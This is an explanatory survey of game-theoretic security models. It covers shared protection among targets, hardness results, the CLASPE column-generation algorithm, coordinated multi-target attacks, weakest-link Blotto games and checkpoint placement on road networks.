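The defender can no longer achieve every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards. Each roster covers a union of neighbourhoods, and the defender can achieve only mixtures of these unions. Gan and colleagues think it unlikely that any short list of linear constraints describes these mixtures.

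The model is an exception to the usual assumption about payoffs, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, only if "covered" means that a resource stands at the target itself. For computation, it is more useful to call a target covered when a resource at any location protects it, because this definition shows that solving one linear program per target still works, while ORIGAMI and the compact version of ERASER do not.

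*Defending with Shared Resources on a Network* (Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu, 2019) also lists "one resource protects one target" and "an attack on one target does not affect others" as separate assumptions of earlier models.

#### Protection that the defender cannot switch off

Earlier methods for scheduling air marshals often assumed that a resource could cover part of a schedule and leave out the rest. A camera, however, covers every junction in its view, so Gan and colleagues assume that a resource always protects the whole neighbourhood of the target it guards.

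Extra protection can hurt the defender when the game is not zero-sum. In the earlier game where the attacker gains 3 from target 2 even when it is covered, the defender got 9.5 instead of 9.67 when a guard had to cover targets 1 and 2 together. The defender loses the same amount if a guard at either target protects both, and the best commitment is again no longer a Nash strategy.

### Why finding the best plan is NP-hard

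Gan and colleagues prove hardness by starting from *set cover*, a standard NP-complete problem. Given some items, a list of permitted groups and a number *K*, the problem is to decide whether *K* or fewer of the groups together include every item. In their example, the items are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the groups are {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}.

The corresponding game has one target for each item and one for each group, seven in all. A group's target and the targets of its items protect each other, and all the group targets protect one another. The defender has *K* resources and gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 if not. The attacker gets the opposite.

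The defender can secure a payoff of 1 only if a single roster covers all seven targets. Two resources placed at {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} do this. One resource cannot protect both item 1 and item 3 from any position, so with only one the defender can get at most 0.5.

A solution to the puzzle usually leaves some groups out, and without the links between group targets, the targets of those groups would be uncovered. A roster may also place resources at item targets, which does not correspond to a choice of groups. The defender can always move such a resource to the target of a group that contains the item, and everything it protected stays protected. A roster that covers every target therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to solve the game would also solve the puzzle.

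The two players' payoffs always add up to 1 in this game, and all the protection is mutual. The difficulty therefore comes from the choice of positions, which is consistent with Xu's equivalence. Finding the heaviest roster now means choosing *K* neighbourhoods whose combined targets have the greatest total weight. This problem, called *weighted maximum coverage*, is NP-hard.

### The CLASPE algorithm

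With 200 targets and 20 resources, there are about 10²⁷ rosters. Gan and colleagues' algorithm, CLASPE, finds the exact optimum without listing them all. It uses *column generation*, a standard way of solving linear programs with too many unknowns to write down:

1. For a chosen target, write the linear program that finds the defender's best plan among those that make this target the attacker's best response. Include only a few rosters.
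2. Solve this small program. Its dual gives every target a weight, which measures how much covering the target would improve the plan.
3. Search for a roster, among those left out, that would improve the plan according to these weights.
4. Add the roster and return to step 2. If no such roster exists, the plan is optimal for the chosen target.

The defender repeats this for other targets and keeps the best plan.

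#### Searching for a new roster

Step 3 is a weighted maximum coverage problem, except that the chosen target's weight can be negative, because covering that target helps the defender if it is attacked but may lead the attacker to choose another target. The other targets' weights are never negative, because covering any of them makes it less tempting to the attacker.

A mixed-integer program can solve the problem exactly. It has a 0-or-1 variable for each position and another for each target's coverage. One set of constraints prevents it from counting a target as covered when no resource protects it. A second set prevents it from counting a protected target as uncovered. Without the second set, the program could raise its objective value by counting the chosen target as uncovered while a neighbouring camera was watching it.

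This program is slow, so CLASPE first tries a greedy method, which places resources one at a time wherever they add the most weight. If no weight is negative, the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the maximum. With a negative weight, it can do much worse. Suppose the defender has three resources, and each of three positions protects a different target of weight 10 along with the chosen target, which has weight −10. Several other positions each protect only a separate target of weight 1. At the first step, any of the three valuable positions would add 10 − 10 = 0, so the greedy method picks one that adds 1. It does the same at the next two steps and ends with 3. Using the three valuable positions would give 30 − 10 = 20, because the penalty applies only once.

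CLASPE therefore runs the greedy method twice, once with the negative weight replaced by 0 and once without the positions that protect the chosen target. It keeps the roster that scores higher under the true weights. In the example, the first run finds the roster worth 20. Using both runs restores the 63% guarantee, provided the size of the negative weight is added to both the score and the maximum before comparing them. The final plan is still exactly optimal, because CLASPE solves the mixed-integer program whenever the greedy method finds no improvement.

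#### Skipping most of the targets

Running column generation for every target would be slow, so CLASPE first computes an upper bound for each target from a much smaller linear program. Its only variables are a position probability and a coverage probability for each target. The program limits a target's coverage to the total probability of the positions that protect it. On the street grid, each junction is protected by five positions, each with probability 2/9. These add up to 10/9, so the program allows full coverage, although two cameras can achieve only 89%.

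The bounds can be too high but never too low. CLASPE works through the targets from the highest bound down and stops when the best plan found so far beats every remaining bound.

#### Experiments

Gan and colleagues tested CLASPE on games with random payoffs, 100 to 200 targets, and enough resources to guard 5% to 50% of them. Each position protected every other target with a fixed probability. Even the slowest games with 200 targets took less than 100 seconds on a desktop computer. Games were hardest when the resources could cover about half the targets.

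In the games with resources for 5% of the targets, the greedy method's average score was at least 97.6% of the maximum by the adjusted measure, far above its guarantee. The upper bounds were so accurate that CLASPE usually ran column generation for just one target, and the highest average was 1.14 targets.

However, random links are a favourable test for the bound. Cameras in a building watch overlapping areas, as on the street grid, where the bound is noticeably too high. A bound that is too high does not change the answer, but it leaves more targets to check.

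### The cost of ignoring shared protection

Gan and colleagues also computed plans that ignored the externalities and tested them in games that had externalities. The defender did significantly worse with these plans than with the best plan, even when links were rare. This held with 50 targets and 5 resources and with 200 targets and 20 resources.

In the game with one guard and targets worth 10, 6 and 4, for example, the best plan for separate targets gives an expected loss of 3.87. The table shows what happens if a guard at either of two targets protects both.

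| Targets that share protection | Loss if the defender ignores it | Loss under the best plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.87 | 2.86 | 71% at target 1 or 2, 29% at target 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 62.5% at target 1 or 3, 37.5% at target 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 62.5% at target 1, 37.5% at target 2 or 3 |

A defender who ignores the link gains nothing from it. The two linked targets become safer than planned, so the attacker strikes the third, which is as exposed as before. To benefit, the defender has to move guard time from the linked targets to the third. This helps most when the link joins the two most valuable targets.

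In a zero-sum game, a defender who overlooks the protection that guarding one target gives its neighbours never loses more than expected, because the extra coverage can only reduce the loss. In other games, the loss can be greater than expected, because extra coverage at one target can divert the attacker to another where the defender has more to lose.

### Guards that can stand anywhere

A patrol boat can protect ships some distance away. *Security Games on a Plane* (Gan, An and colleagues, 2017) lets the defender place resources at any point, and each resource protects every target within a fixed distance. If that distance is 1 and two targets are 1.5 apart, a resource midway between them protects both, but a resource at either target protects only that one. If five targets are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a resource at the centre protects all five, but one at any of the targets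 protects only that target.

The defender can choose any point in the plane, but many points protect the same targets. Circles around each target, with a radius equal to the protection distance, divide the plane into regions, and every point within a region protects the same targets. The number of regions grows with the square of the number of targets, so 100 targets produce at most about 10,000. Taking one point from each region turns the game back into the 2015 model, which column generation can solve.

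The game is still NP-hard with this simpler geometry, even when it is zero-sum. This follows by the same kind of argument as for set cover, because deciding whether a given number of equal disks can cover a set of points is NP-complete.

If the game is not zero-sum, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP. The proof adds a distant target to the disk puzzle. The defender wants the attacker to choose this target, but the attacker will do so only if every other target is covered all the time. Covering the others 99% of the time gives the defender almost no payoff, so even an approximate solution would reveal whether the disks can cover the points.

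#### An approximation for zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, slightly less coverage causes only a slightly greater loss, so an approximation is possible. The planner lays a grid over the plane with lines *l* units apart, where one unit is the diameter of a resource's protected area, and discards every resource whose protected area crosses a line. The cells then no longer affect each other, so the planner can find good placements within each cell and then divide the resources among the cells.

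Discarding resources reduces coverage, but the planner can limit the loss by averaging over *l* grids, each shifted diagonally by one more unit. Each protected area crosses the lines of at most two of these grids, so every target keeps at least 1 − 2/*l* of its original coverage. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the planner is therefore guaranteed at least the same fraction of the best payoff, which is 80% when *l* = 10.

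The running time is polynomial for any fixed *l*, but checking every placement within a cell takes time proportional to the number of targets raised to the power 4*l*², and here that exponent is 400. Gan and colleagues replaced this step with a mixed-integer program. Their version was much faster than the exact method on large games, and its plans were usually close to optimal.

In tests with 100 targets and 20 resources, free placement helped most when the targets had similar payoffs. When payoffs varied widely, placing resources only at targets did nearly as well, probably because a few targets then mattered much more than the rest.

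#### Patrols on a line

Shared protection is much easier to handle in one dimension. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2017) studies a zero-sum game in which patrols move along a line at limited speed and protect everything within a fixed distance. The targets may also move, and their values may change, as when a ferry carries fewer passengers at night. The algorithm finds the exact optimum in polynomial time.

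Identical patrols on a line never need to pass each other, so the planner can list them in order and represent their positions at any moment as a path through a network. A mixture of positions becomes a flow through that network, which a linear program can optimise, with extra constraints to enforce the speed limit between one moment and the next. Patrols on a plane have no such order, and the game there is NP-hard even if nothing moves.

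In *A Memetic Approach for Sequential Security Games on a Plane*, Karwowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues (2019) model moving targets in two dimensions, with patrol boats protecting ferries that sail back and forth on fixed routes. They use an evolutionary search that improves a population of mixed strategies. The search found the best plan in the vast majority of games small enough to solve exactly, but it cannot guarantee the best plan in larger games.

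### How many detectors a network needs

A utility company may want to know how many detectors it needs to catch a given share of attacks. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, answer this using two numbers: the smallest number of detectors that can monitor every component at once, and the largest number of components so far apart that no single detector can monitor two of them.

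Suppose a company has a pipeline with nine sections in a row, and a detector monitors its own section and those next to it. The fewest detectors that can monitor the whole pipeline is 3, placed at sections 2, 5 and 8. The most sections that can be chosen so that no detector monitors two of them is also 3, for example sections 1, 4 and 7. With only one detector, the company can place it at section 2, 5 or 8 at random with equal probability and catch a third of attacks. It can't do better, because an attacker who chooses evenly among sections 1, 4 and 7 escapes at least two times in three.

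When the two numbers differ, they give only a range for the best detection rate. Monitoring the whole street grid takes three cameras, so the first number is 3, but for any two junctions there is a position that sees both, so the second is 1. With two cameras, the range is 67% to 100%, and the true rate is 89%. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, but Dahan and colleagues found that standard software could find them for large pipeline networks.

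### When damage spreads as well

The defender needs a different plan when a link shares protection than when it spreads damage. In the three-target game, the defender kept the guard at target 3 for 41% of the time when an attack there could spread to target 1 and a guard at target 1 couldn't stop it. The possible spread increased the defender's loss from an attack on target 3. If a guard at target 1 also protects target 3, the guard never has to stand at target 3.

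Li and colleagues study both kinds of link together. Their defender divides a fixed resource among the targets in any fractions, without randomising. Each target's protection is its own share plus a weighted part of its neighbours' shares, as when police in one district help the next. Each target has two thresholds. Protection above the upper one stops an attack completely. Protection between the two saves the target itself, but the attack still does reduced damage if some neighbour is below its own lower threshold.

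Target independence fails when a target has enough resources to protect itself but not enough to stop an attack from spreading. Suppose two regions each need one unit of resource to protect themselves and three to stop an attack from spreading. If each has one unit, an attack on either does no damage. If the second region loses its unit, an attack on the first does damage by spreading to the second, although the first region's protection has not changed.

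| | Attack harms only its target | Damage can reach neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Each resource protects one target** | polynomial | polynomial (maximum flow) |
| **Neighbours share protection** | polynomial (linear programming) | NP-hard |

Shared protection alone leaves this game easy to solve, whereas it made Gan and colleagues' game NP-hard. This is because the defender here can place a third of a unit at each of three targets, while a camera has to be in one place. Sharing need not make a game hard to solve when resources are easy to divide, as money and staff hours are.

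When both kinds of link are present, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee damage within any fixed factor of the minimum unless P = NP. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that, with twice the resource, keeps the damage no higher than the best plan would with the original amount.

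## When several targets are attacked together

In most of the models so far, the attacker strikes a single target. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2008 Mumbai attacks each hit several places at once, and *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) cites both as reasons to model attackers who can attack several targets at once.

Additivity places no restriction on a single attack, but with several it rules out any interaction between the losses.

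Two targets are *complementary* if losing both does more damage than the two separate losses combined, and *substitutable* if it does less. Two bridges that back each other up are complementary, because destroying one increases the damage done by destroying the other. Two doors to the same vault are substitutable, because a thief who has opened one gains nothing from opening the other. The terms describe the value of the attacks, so the bridges are complementary even though a traffic engineer might call them substitutes because either can carry the traffic.

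### When the payoffs add up

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium when payoffs add up across targets. The players' expected payoffs then depend only on each target's probabilities of being attacked and covered, not on the joint distribution of coverage, as is also true with one attack.

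In equilibrium, the attacker strikes the targets with the highest expected payoffs, and the defender guards the targets where a guard is most valuable. As before, a guard's value is the probability that the target is attacked multiplied by the benefit of covering it. If several targets tie for a player's last attack or guard, the player can randomise among them.

The algorithm starts with no guards and gradually adds guard time, adjusting both players' strategies to keep them in equilibrium. Korzhyk works through a game with four targets, three guards and two attacks.

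| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender's benefit from covering an attacked target | Final coverage | Final attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 81% | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 68% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 52% | 60% |

The run begins like this:

1. With no guards, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2.
2. The first guard time goes to target 2, where covering an attack helps the defender twice as much as at target 1. At a coverage of 1/3, the attacker's payoff there has fallen to 3, which is also what target 3 offers.
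3. Any more coverage at target 2 alone would send that attack to target 3. The algorithm therefore moves 40% of the attack probability from target 2 to target 3. A guard is now worth the same at both, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3.
4. The algorithm adds coverage to both targets at the same rate, which keeps the attacker indifferent between them, until target 4 becomes equally attractive.

In the final equilibrium, the attacker always strikes target 2, even though it always has a guard. An attack there still yields 1, while an attack on any of the other three targets yields about 0.97.

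As guard time increases, each target moves through a fixed series of stages without going back. The number of steps is therefore at most six times the number of targets, and the total running time is quadratic. The equilibria also have the *interchange property*: if each player picks a strategy from any equilibrium, the pair is itself an equilibrium. A defender whose plan the attacker can't observe therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

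Clanin and Bhattacharya object that this procedure reveals little about what the equilibria look like. They sort the equilibria into seven types and give formulas for the strategies and payoffs in each. Their own algorithm takes cubic time in general, and quadratic time when the attacker gains nothing from a covered target.

### Why commitment becomes hard

If the attacker can observe the defender's plan, the defender needs a Stackelberg strategy instead, and with several attacks this may no longer be a Nash strategy. Korzhyk proves that finding a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard even when payoffs add up and the defender has a single guard.

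The proof uses the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the attacker can make three attacks. The defender would lose 10, 8 and 8 from attacks on three of the targets, and a guard can deter an attack but not reduce its damage. The attacker loses interest in the first target if its coverage probability is at least 0.6, and in each of the other two if it is at least 0.5. The attacker can redirect any deterred attacks to three other targets, which are worthless.

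The guard's coverage can add up to at most 1. Deterring an attack on the first target takes 0.6, which leaves too little to deter an attack on either of the others, so the guard avoids a loss of 10. Deterring attacks on the second and third targets takes all the coverage and avoids a loss of 16. Choosing which targets to deter is a knapsack problem, in which the required coverage is the weight and the avoided loss is the value.

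With a single attack, the defender avoids this difficulty by solving one linear program for each target. The same method needs one program for each combination of targets when there are several attacks. For 100 targets, that means 4,950 programs if the attacker strikes two of them and about 17 trillion if the attacker strikes ten. The hardness result therefore applies when the number of attacks can grow with the number of targets. Planning against an attacker with two or three teams is much easier, as long as the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each target.

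### A network with two kinds of pair

In Wang and Shroff's 20-node network from earlier, a defender who wrongly assumes additivity can underestimate or overestimate the loss from a joint attack. Removing either node 1 or node 2 lowers the network's value by 39, but removing both lowers it by 238, well above the sum of 78. For nodes 3 and 4, the joint loss is smaller than the sum. Removing node 3 cuts off one other node, which leaves parts of 18 and 1, so the network's value falls from 400 to 18² + 1² = 325, a loss of 75. Removing node 4 instead gives the same loss. Removing both leaves parts of 16, 1 and 1, worth 258, so the loss is 142 rather than 150.

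| Nodes removed | Sum of separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 78 | 238 |
| 3 and 4 | 150 | 142 |

These differences can be explained by counting connections, since squaring the size of a connected part gives the number of ordered pairs of nodes within it, including each node paired with itself. Nodes 1 and 2 carry the only routes between two groups of nine nodes, so removing both breaks 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 connections that would survive the loss of either one alone. Removing nodes 3 and 4 together does less damage than the sum of their separate losses. Eight connections link node 3 and its dependent node to node 4 and its dependent node, and removing either node 3 or node 4 breaks all eight, so adding the separate losses counts them twice.

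In the example, the defender covers either nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 3 and 4, and the attacker strikes one of the same two pairs. The game is zero-sum. If the defender covers the first pair with probability *p*, the expected losses are

- (1 − *p*) × (loss of nodes 1 and 2) if the attacker strikes the first pair
- *p* × (loss of nodes 3 and 4) if the attacker strikes the second.

The best plan makes these equal. Under additivity, 78 × (1 − *p*) = 150 × *p*, so *p* = 78/228, or 0.34. With the actual losses, 238 × (1 − *p*) = 142 × *p*, so *p* = 238/380, or 0.63.

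| Plan | Coverage of nodes 1 and 2 | Loss if the attacker strikes 1 and 2 | Loss if the attacker strikes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes additivity | 0.34 | 157 | 49 |
| Uses the actual losses | 0.63 | 89 | 89 |

The defender who assumes additivity expects to lose 51 but loses 157, because the attacker strikes the first pair. The defender neglects this pair, which matters most, because each of its targets looks unimportant on its own.

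The better plan is optimal only if the guards must stay together. If they can split up, covering just one of nodes 1 and 2 reduces the loss from an attack on both from 238 to 39. We can compare three plans that use two guards.

| Plan | Loss if the attacker strikes 1 and 2 | Loss if the attacker strikes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair covered on half of the days | 119 | 71 |
| One node of each pair covered every day, chosen at random | 39 | 75 |
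| As above on 87% of days, and nodes 3 and 4 covered on the rest | 65 | 65 |

The first two plans both cover every node half the time, but the worst loss is 119 under one and 75 under the other. The third plan reduces it to 65. A defender who assumed that payoffs add up would miss this opportunity too, because the first two plans would seem equally good and there would seem to be no reason to split the guards.

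### Separating out the joint effects

A defender facing two attacks therefore needs to know how often each pair of targets is uncovered at the same time. Wang and Shroff use the *Möbius transform* to separate the effect of losing a group of targets together from the effects of losing smaller groups within it.

Write *B*(*U*) for the attacker's gain from successfully attacking every target in a group *U*. The joint effect of the group is

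*J*(*U*) = Σ (−1)^(|*U*| − |*V*|) × *B*(*V*),

where the sum runs over all groups *V* contained in *U*, and |*U*| is the number of targets in *U*. For a single target, this is just its own payoff. For a pair, it is the payoff from both targets minus the two separate payoffs:

- For nodes 1 and 2, it is 238 − 39 − 39 = 160.
- For nodes 3 and 4, it is 142 − 75 − 75 = −8.

The sign of the joint effect shows whether a pair of targets is complementary or substitutable. For three targets, the joint effect is the payoff from attacking all three, minus the payoffs of the three pairs, plus the payoffs of the three single targets. If a site has three power lines and loses power only when all three fail, every single target and every pair has a joint effect of zero, and the joint effect of all three is the entire loss. Under additivity, every group of two or more targets has a joint effect of zero.

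Adding up the joint effects of all the groups within *U* gives back *B*(*U*). For nodes 1 and 2, 39 + 39 + 160 = 238. This makes it possible to write the expected loss from any attack as a weighted sum. If the attacker strikes a set of targets *A* and gains nothing from covered ones, then

expected loss = Σ *J*(*V*) × P(every target in *V* is uncovered),

where the sum runs over the groups *V* within *A*. An attack on nodes 1 and 2 costs 39 × P(1 uncovered) + 39 × P(2 uncovered) + 160 × P(both uncovered). If a guard is always at one of the two nodes, the last term vanishes and the first two add up to 39.

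The expression is linear, as it was for a single attack, but its unknowns now include probabilities for groups of targets. Wang and colleagues describe each group as a "virtual target" with its own payoff. The maximum number of targets the attacker can attack determines how many virtual targets the defender has to consider. For 100 targets, the numbers are as follows:

| Maximum number of attacks | Groups to consider |
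|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 166,750 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |

If the maximum group size is fixed, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of targets. If the payoffs from blocked attacks are also non-additive, the defender needs each group's probability of being fully covered as well.

Written this way, the game still satisfies target independence if each pair of nodes is treated as one large target. The pair's security configuration specifies which of its two nodes are covered, and the payoff from an attack on the pair depends only on that configuration. But the pairs overlap, so the defender cannot set each pair's configuration separately. For example, a guard at node 1 changes the configuration of all 19 pairs that contain node 1.

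### From the game to the choice of a roster

For a single attack, Xu proved that solving the game is as hard as finding the roster that covers the greatest total weight. Wang and Shroff extended this equivalence to several attacks by giving weights, which can be positive or negative, to groups as well as to single targets. A group's weight counts only if the roster covers every target in the group, and the problem is to find the roster with the highest total.

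Wang and Shroff prove that, when the number of attacks has a fixed limit, the defender's strong Stackelberg equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if and only if this choice of roster can be made in polynomial time. They prove the same for Nash equilibria in zero-sum games with any payoffs, and in other games with additive payoffs. With additive payoffs, the result for Nash equilibria needs no limit on the number of attacks.

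If payoffs add across targets, only single targets have weights, so the problem is the same as with one attack. The earlier results for police patrols, boats and air marshals therefore carry over to games with more than one attack.

Without additivity, the problem becomes NP-hard for just two attacks, even if guards are identical and can stand anywhere, which is the easiest case for a single attack. Suppose some pairs of targets are linked, and each linked pair has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. With *m* guards, a roster earns the maximum of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 only if every two of the covered targets are linked. Deciding whether such a roster exists is the *clique problem*, which is NP-hard.

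### Joint effects that keep the game tractable

Wang and colleagues found easier cases by letting the defender protect any number of targets, at a cost for each, instead of giving it a fixed number of guards. Both players place the same value on the damage, but each has its own costs. Wang and colleagues apply this model to attacks on networks, with the following results.

| Joint effects of groups | Computing the best plan |
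|---|---|
| None, because payoffs add up | polynomial |
| Only within small, separate blocks of targets | polynomial |
| All negative, with a fixed limit on attacks | polynomial |
| Any, with at least two attacks | NP-hard |

When blocks are small, the defender can check every possibility within each one. Suppose 1,000 targets fall into 100 blocks of ten, and joint effects occur only within blocks. Each block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of protected targets, so the defender has about 100,000 cases to check, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without the blocks. For the checking to stay manageable, block size can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of targets.

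Negative joint effects help for a different reason. If the targets are substitutable, the harm from leaving one more target uncovered shrinks as the number of other uncovered targets grows. Functions with this property are *submodular*, and known algorithms can minimise them in polynomial time. If the targets are complementary, the harm grows instead. Suppose the defender loses heavily whenever the attacker finds both ends of a link uncovered. To avoid these losses, the defender has to protect at least one end of every link, and doing so with the fewest resources is the NP-hard *vertex cover* problem.

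Tree-shaped networks belong to the easy class when the attacker tries to break connections. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so two attacks can't combine to break a connection that neither would break alone. Their effects can only overlap, like those of the attacks on nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 1 and 2 are complementary because they lie on alternative routes, which a tree doesn't have. Wang and colleagues suggest sensor networks as an application, since many of them are trees.

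Replacing the fixed number of guards with a price per target is essential. With a fixed number of guards and substitutable targets, the defender would want to leave uncovered a set of targets whose losses overlap as much as possible. Finding a set of a given size with the most overlapping pairs is hard, because it again includes the clique problem.

#### Ignoring small joint effects

For networks outside these classes, Wang and colleagues propose setting small joint effects to zero, hoping that the rest fall into small blocks. If the attacker can strike at most *c* targets and every discarded effect is at most *ε* in size, the computed value of the game is off by at most 2^(*c* + 1) × *ε*.

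In the 20-node example, a defender could ignore the joint effect of −8 and keep the one of 160. The defender would then treat the loss of nodes 3 and 4 as 150 and cover nodes 1 and 2 with probability 238/388, or 0.61. This raises the worst loss from 89 to 92. The guarantee for two attacks and *ε* = 8 allows an error of 64, far more than the actual increase of about 3.

The method works well if a network has few large joint effects. In simulations on random networks, Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of joint effects were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share rose to almost 99% in larger networks. On random networks and a 39-node Italian communications network, discarding small effects removed about 90% of the groups at an approximation error of 0.05. The defender still has to find the few pairs like nodes 1 and 2 in those networks. Calculating the joint effects requires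 simulating every attack on up to *c* targets, which is practical when *c* is 2 but soon takes a lot of computation as *c* grows.

Clanin and Bhattacharya go further and replace the whole game with an additive one. They prove that every non-additive game has exactly one nearest additive game, which the fast algorithms for additive games can then solve. But the nearest additive game can still be far from the original, and no additive game can represent a pair of targets that matter only when attacked together. If a planner fits additive values to the losses from nodes 1 and 2 by least squares, the best value for each node is 92.3. That is more than double the actual loss from a single attack, yet it still understates the loss from a double attack by 53.

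### When one breach defeats the whole system

A computer network may have many entry points, any one of which gives an intruder access to the whole network. The defender has a *weakest-link* objective, because the network is secure only if every entry point is secure. The entry points are perfect substitutes for the attacker, since one breach is worth 1 and further breaches add nothing. The joint effect of any pair is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A model that assumed additivity would wrongly count a second breach as further damage.

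*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, March 2026) analyses this objective with a *Colonel Blotto* game, in which two players divide limited budgets among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Here each entry point is a contest. The attacker succeeds by outspending the defender at any one of them, so the defender needs to at least match the attacker's spending at all of them.

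If there are *n* entry points and the defender's budget is *b* times the attacker's, the equilibrium probability that the system stays secure is

- *b*/(2*n*) if *b* is less than *n*
- 1 − *n*/(2*b*) if *b* is at least *n*.

The table gives the results for ten entry points.

| Defender's budget divided by attacker's | Probability that the system stays secure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
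| 50 | 90% |

If there were only one entry point, a defender with the same budget as the attacker would have a 50% chance of keeping the attacker out. With ten entry points, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for the same chance. Each additional entry point raises the budget needed for a given level of security by the same amount.

In equilibrium, the defender draws a random amount and spends that amount at each entry point, while the attacker puts everything into one entry point chosen at random. The case where the defender has the larger budget shows why. Suppose the attacker's budget is 1, and the defender's spending at each of the *n* entry points is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2*b*/*n*, so that its total spending averages *b*. Because the defender spends the same amount everywhere, the attacker breaks in only if its largest single commitment exceeds that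 amount, and any money it spends elsewhere is wasted. Committing the whole budget to one point succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (2*b*/*n*) = *n*/(2*b*), and dividing the budget can only lower the chance.

#### How the contest differs from committing to coverage

In the Blotto game, both players choose at the same time, whereas in a Stackelberg game the attacker first observes the defender's probabilities. Despite this difference, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide because one player's gain is the other's loss.

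A more important difference is how protection works. In a security game, a target is either covered or uncovered, and an attacker can't overwhelm a guard by sending more people to the same place. In the Blotto game, the player who commits more to a target wins it. Suppose nine guards protect ten entry points in a security game, and a guard always stops an attack. The defender's best plan is to leave one entry point uncovered at random. The system then stays secure with probability 90% against one attack, 80% against two and 50% against five, because the attacker tries a different entry point with each attack. In the Blotto game, an attacker with extra resources concentrates them on fewer targets instead.

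The equilibrium result also assumes a looser budget. It comes from the *General Lotto* game, in which each player has to stay within budget only on average. The defender in the example above sometimes spends almost twice its budget of *b*. That may be acceptable for computing power rented by the hour, but a police force with nine officers on duty can't send out eighteen. When each contest has its own value and the values add up, the averaged version gives nearly the same payoffs as the strict one for about ten or more contests, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. That comparison doesn't cover the weakest-link objective, where the defender's spending rises and falls at all entry points together and so can't even out across them.

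Some systems combine substitutable and complementary targets. A message gets through a communications network if every node along at least one route is working. To stop it, the attacker has to break every route, so the routes are complementary. But breaking any one node on a route breaks that route, so the nodes along it are substitutable. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how researchers have built solutions for such networks by combining the weakest-link result with the result for the opposite case, in which the defender needs to hold only one target.

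## When an attack moves through the network

Some attackers have to travel through a network to reach their target, unlike those who cut the routes of a communications network. Examples are a gunman who lands on a coast and drives to a hotel, and an intruder who breaks into one computer to reach another. The defender can stop such an attacker anywhere along the way, so the outcome depends on defences far from the point of entry. The spread assumption then fails, and the defender can no longer calculate the total loss from each attack in advance.

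### Attackers who follow a route

After the attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. *Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010) models this kind of problem as a game on a map, with junctions as nodes and streets as edges. The attacker enters at one of several points, such as a landing place on the coast, and takes any route to a target. The defender places a fixed number of checkpoints on streets. If the route crosses a checkpoint, the attack fails and both players get 0. Otherwise the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. As usual, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities before choosing.

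Moving a checkpoint between two distant streets can change the result of an attack on a hotel, even though the hotel's own protection stays the same. With cameras, targets were independent once "covered" meant protected by a camera at any location. That definition does not make targets independent here, because one roster may block some routes to the hotel and leave others open. Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues (2016), in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, give this as the reason nobody had found a compact model of the game like the one for independent targets.

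The defender could restore target independence by treating every route as a separate target that is either blocked or open. But a network of 20 nodes with a link between every pair has more than 10¹⁸ routes, and five checkpoints can be placed on its 190 links in about 2 billion ways.

The best plan is easy to find if all targets are equally valuable. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues) explains a method that goes back to Washburn and Wood. It uses the *minimum cut*, the smallest set of streets whose closure would separate every entry point from every target. Suppose the minimum cut has six streets and the police have two checkpoints. Placing them on two of the six streets at random catches the attacker at least a third of the time, because every route crosses the cut. No plan can do better, because a map with a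 minimum cut of six also has six routes that share no street. Two checkpoints can block at most two of these routes, so an attacker who picks one of the six at random gets through at least two times in three.

### Why street probabilities are not enough

When targets differ in value, the defender would like to choose a checkpoint probability for each street and work out the rosters afterwards. This approach runs into difficulty even on a route with only two streets. Suppose the police check each street on half of all days, and the target at the end of the route is worth 10.

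| When the police check the two streets | Chance of catching the attacker | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same day | 100% | 0 |
| Independently of each other | 75% | 2.5 |
| Always on the same day | 50% | 5 |

A second checkpoint on the same route is wasted, because the first has already stopped the attacker. The chance of interception is therefore

P(first street checked) + P(second street checked) − P(both checked),

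and the last term depends on the joint distribution.

If the attacker instead paid a fine at each checkpoint and drove on, the expected total would be the same under all three plans, because the total is just the sum of the fines. *Layered Graph Security Games* finds the same divide in a broader class of zero-sum games on networks. A Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time when payoffs are linear, but even one best response can be intractable to compute when payoffs are binary, as when the attacker either gets through or does not.

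#### An approximation that adds up the streets

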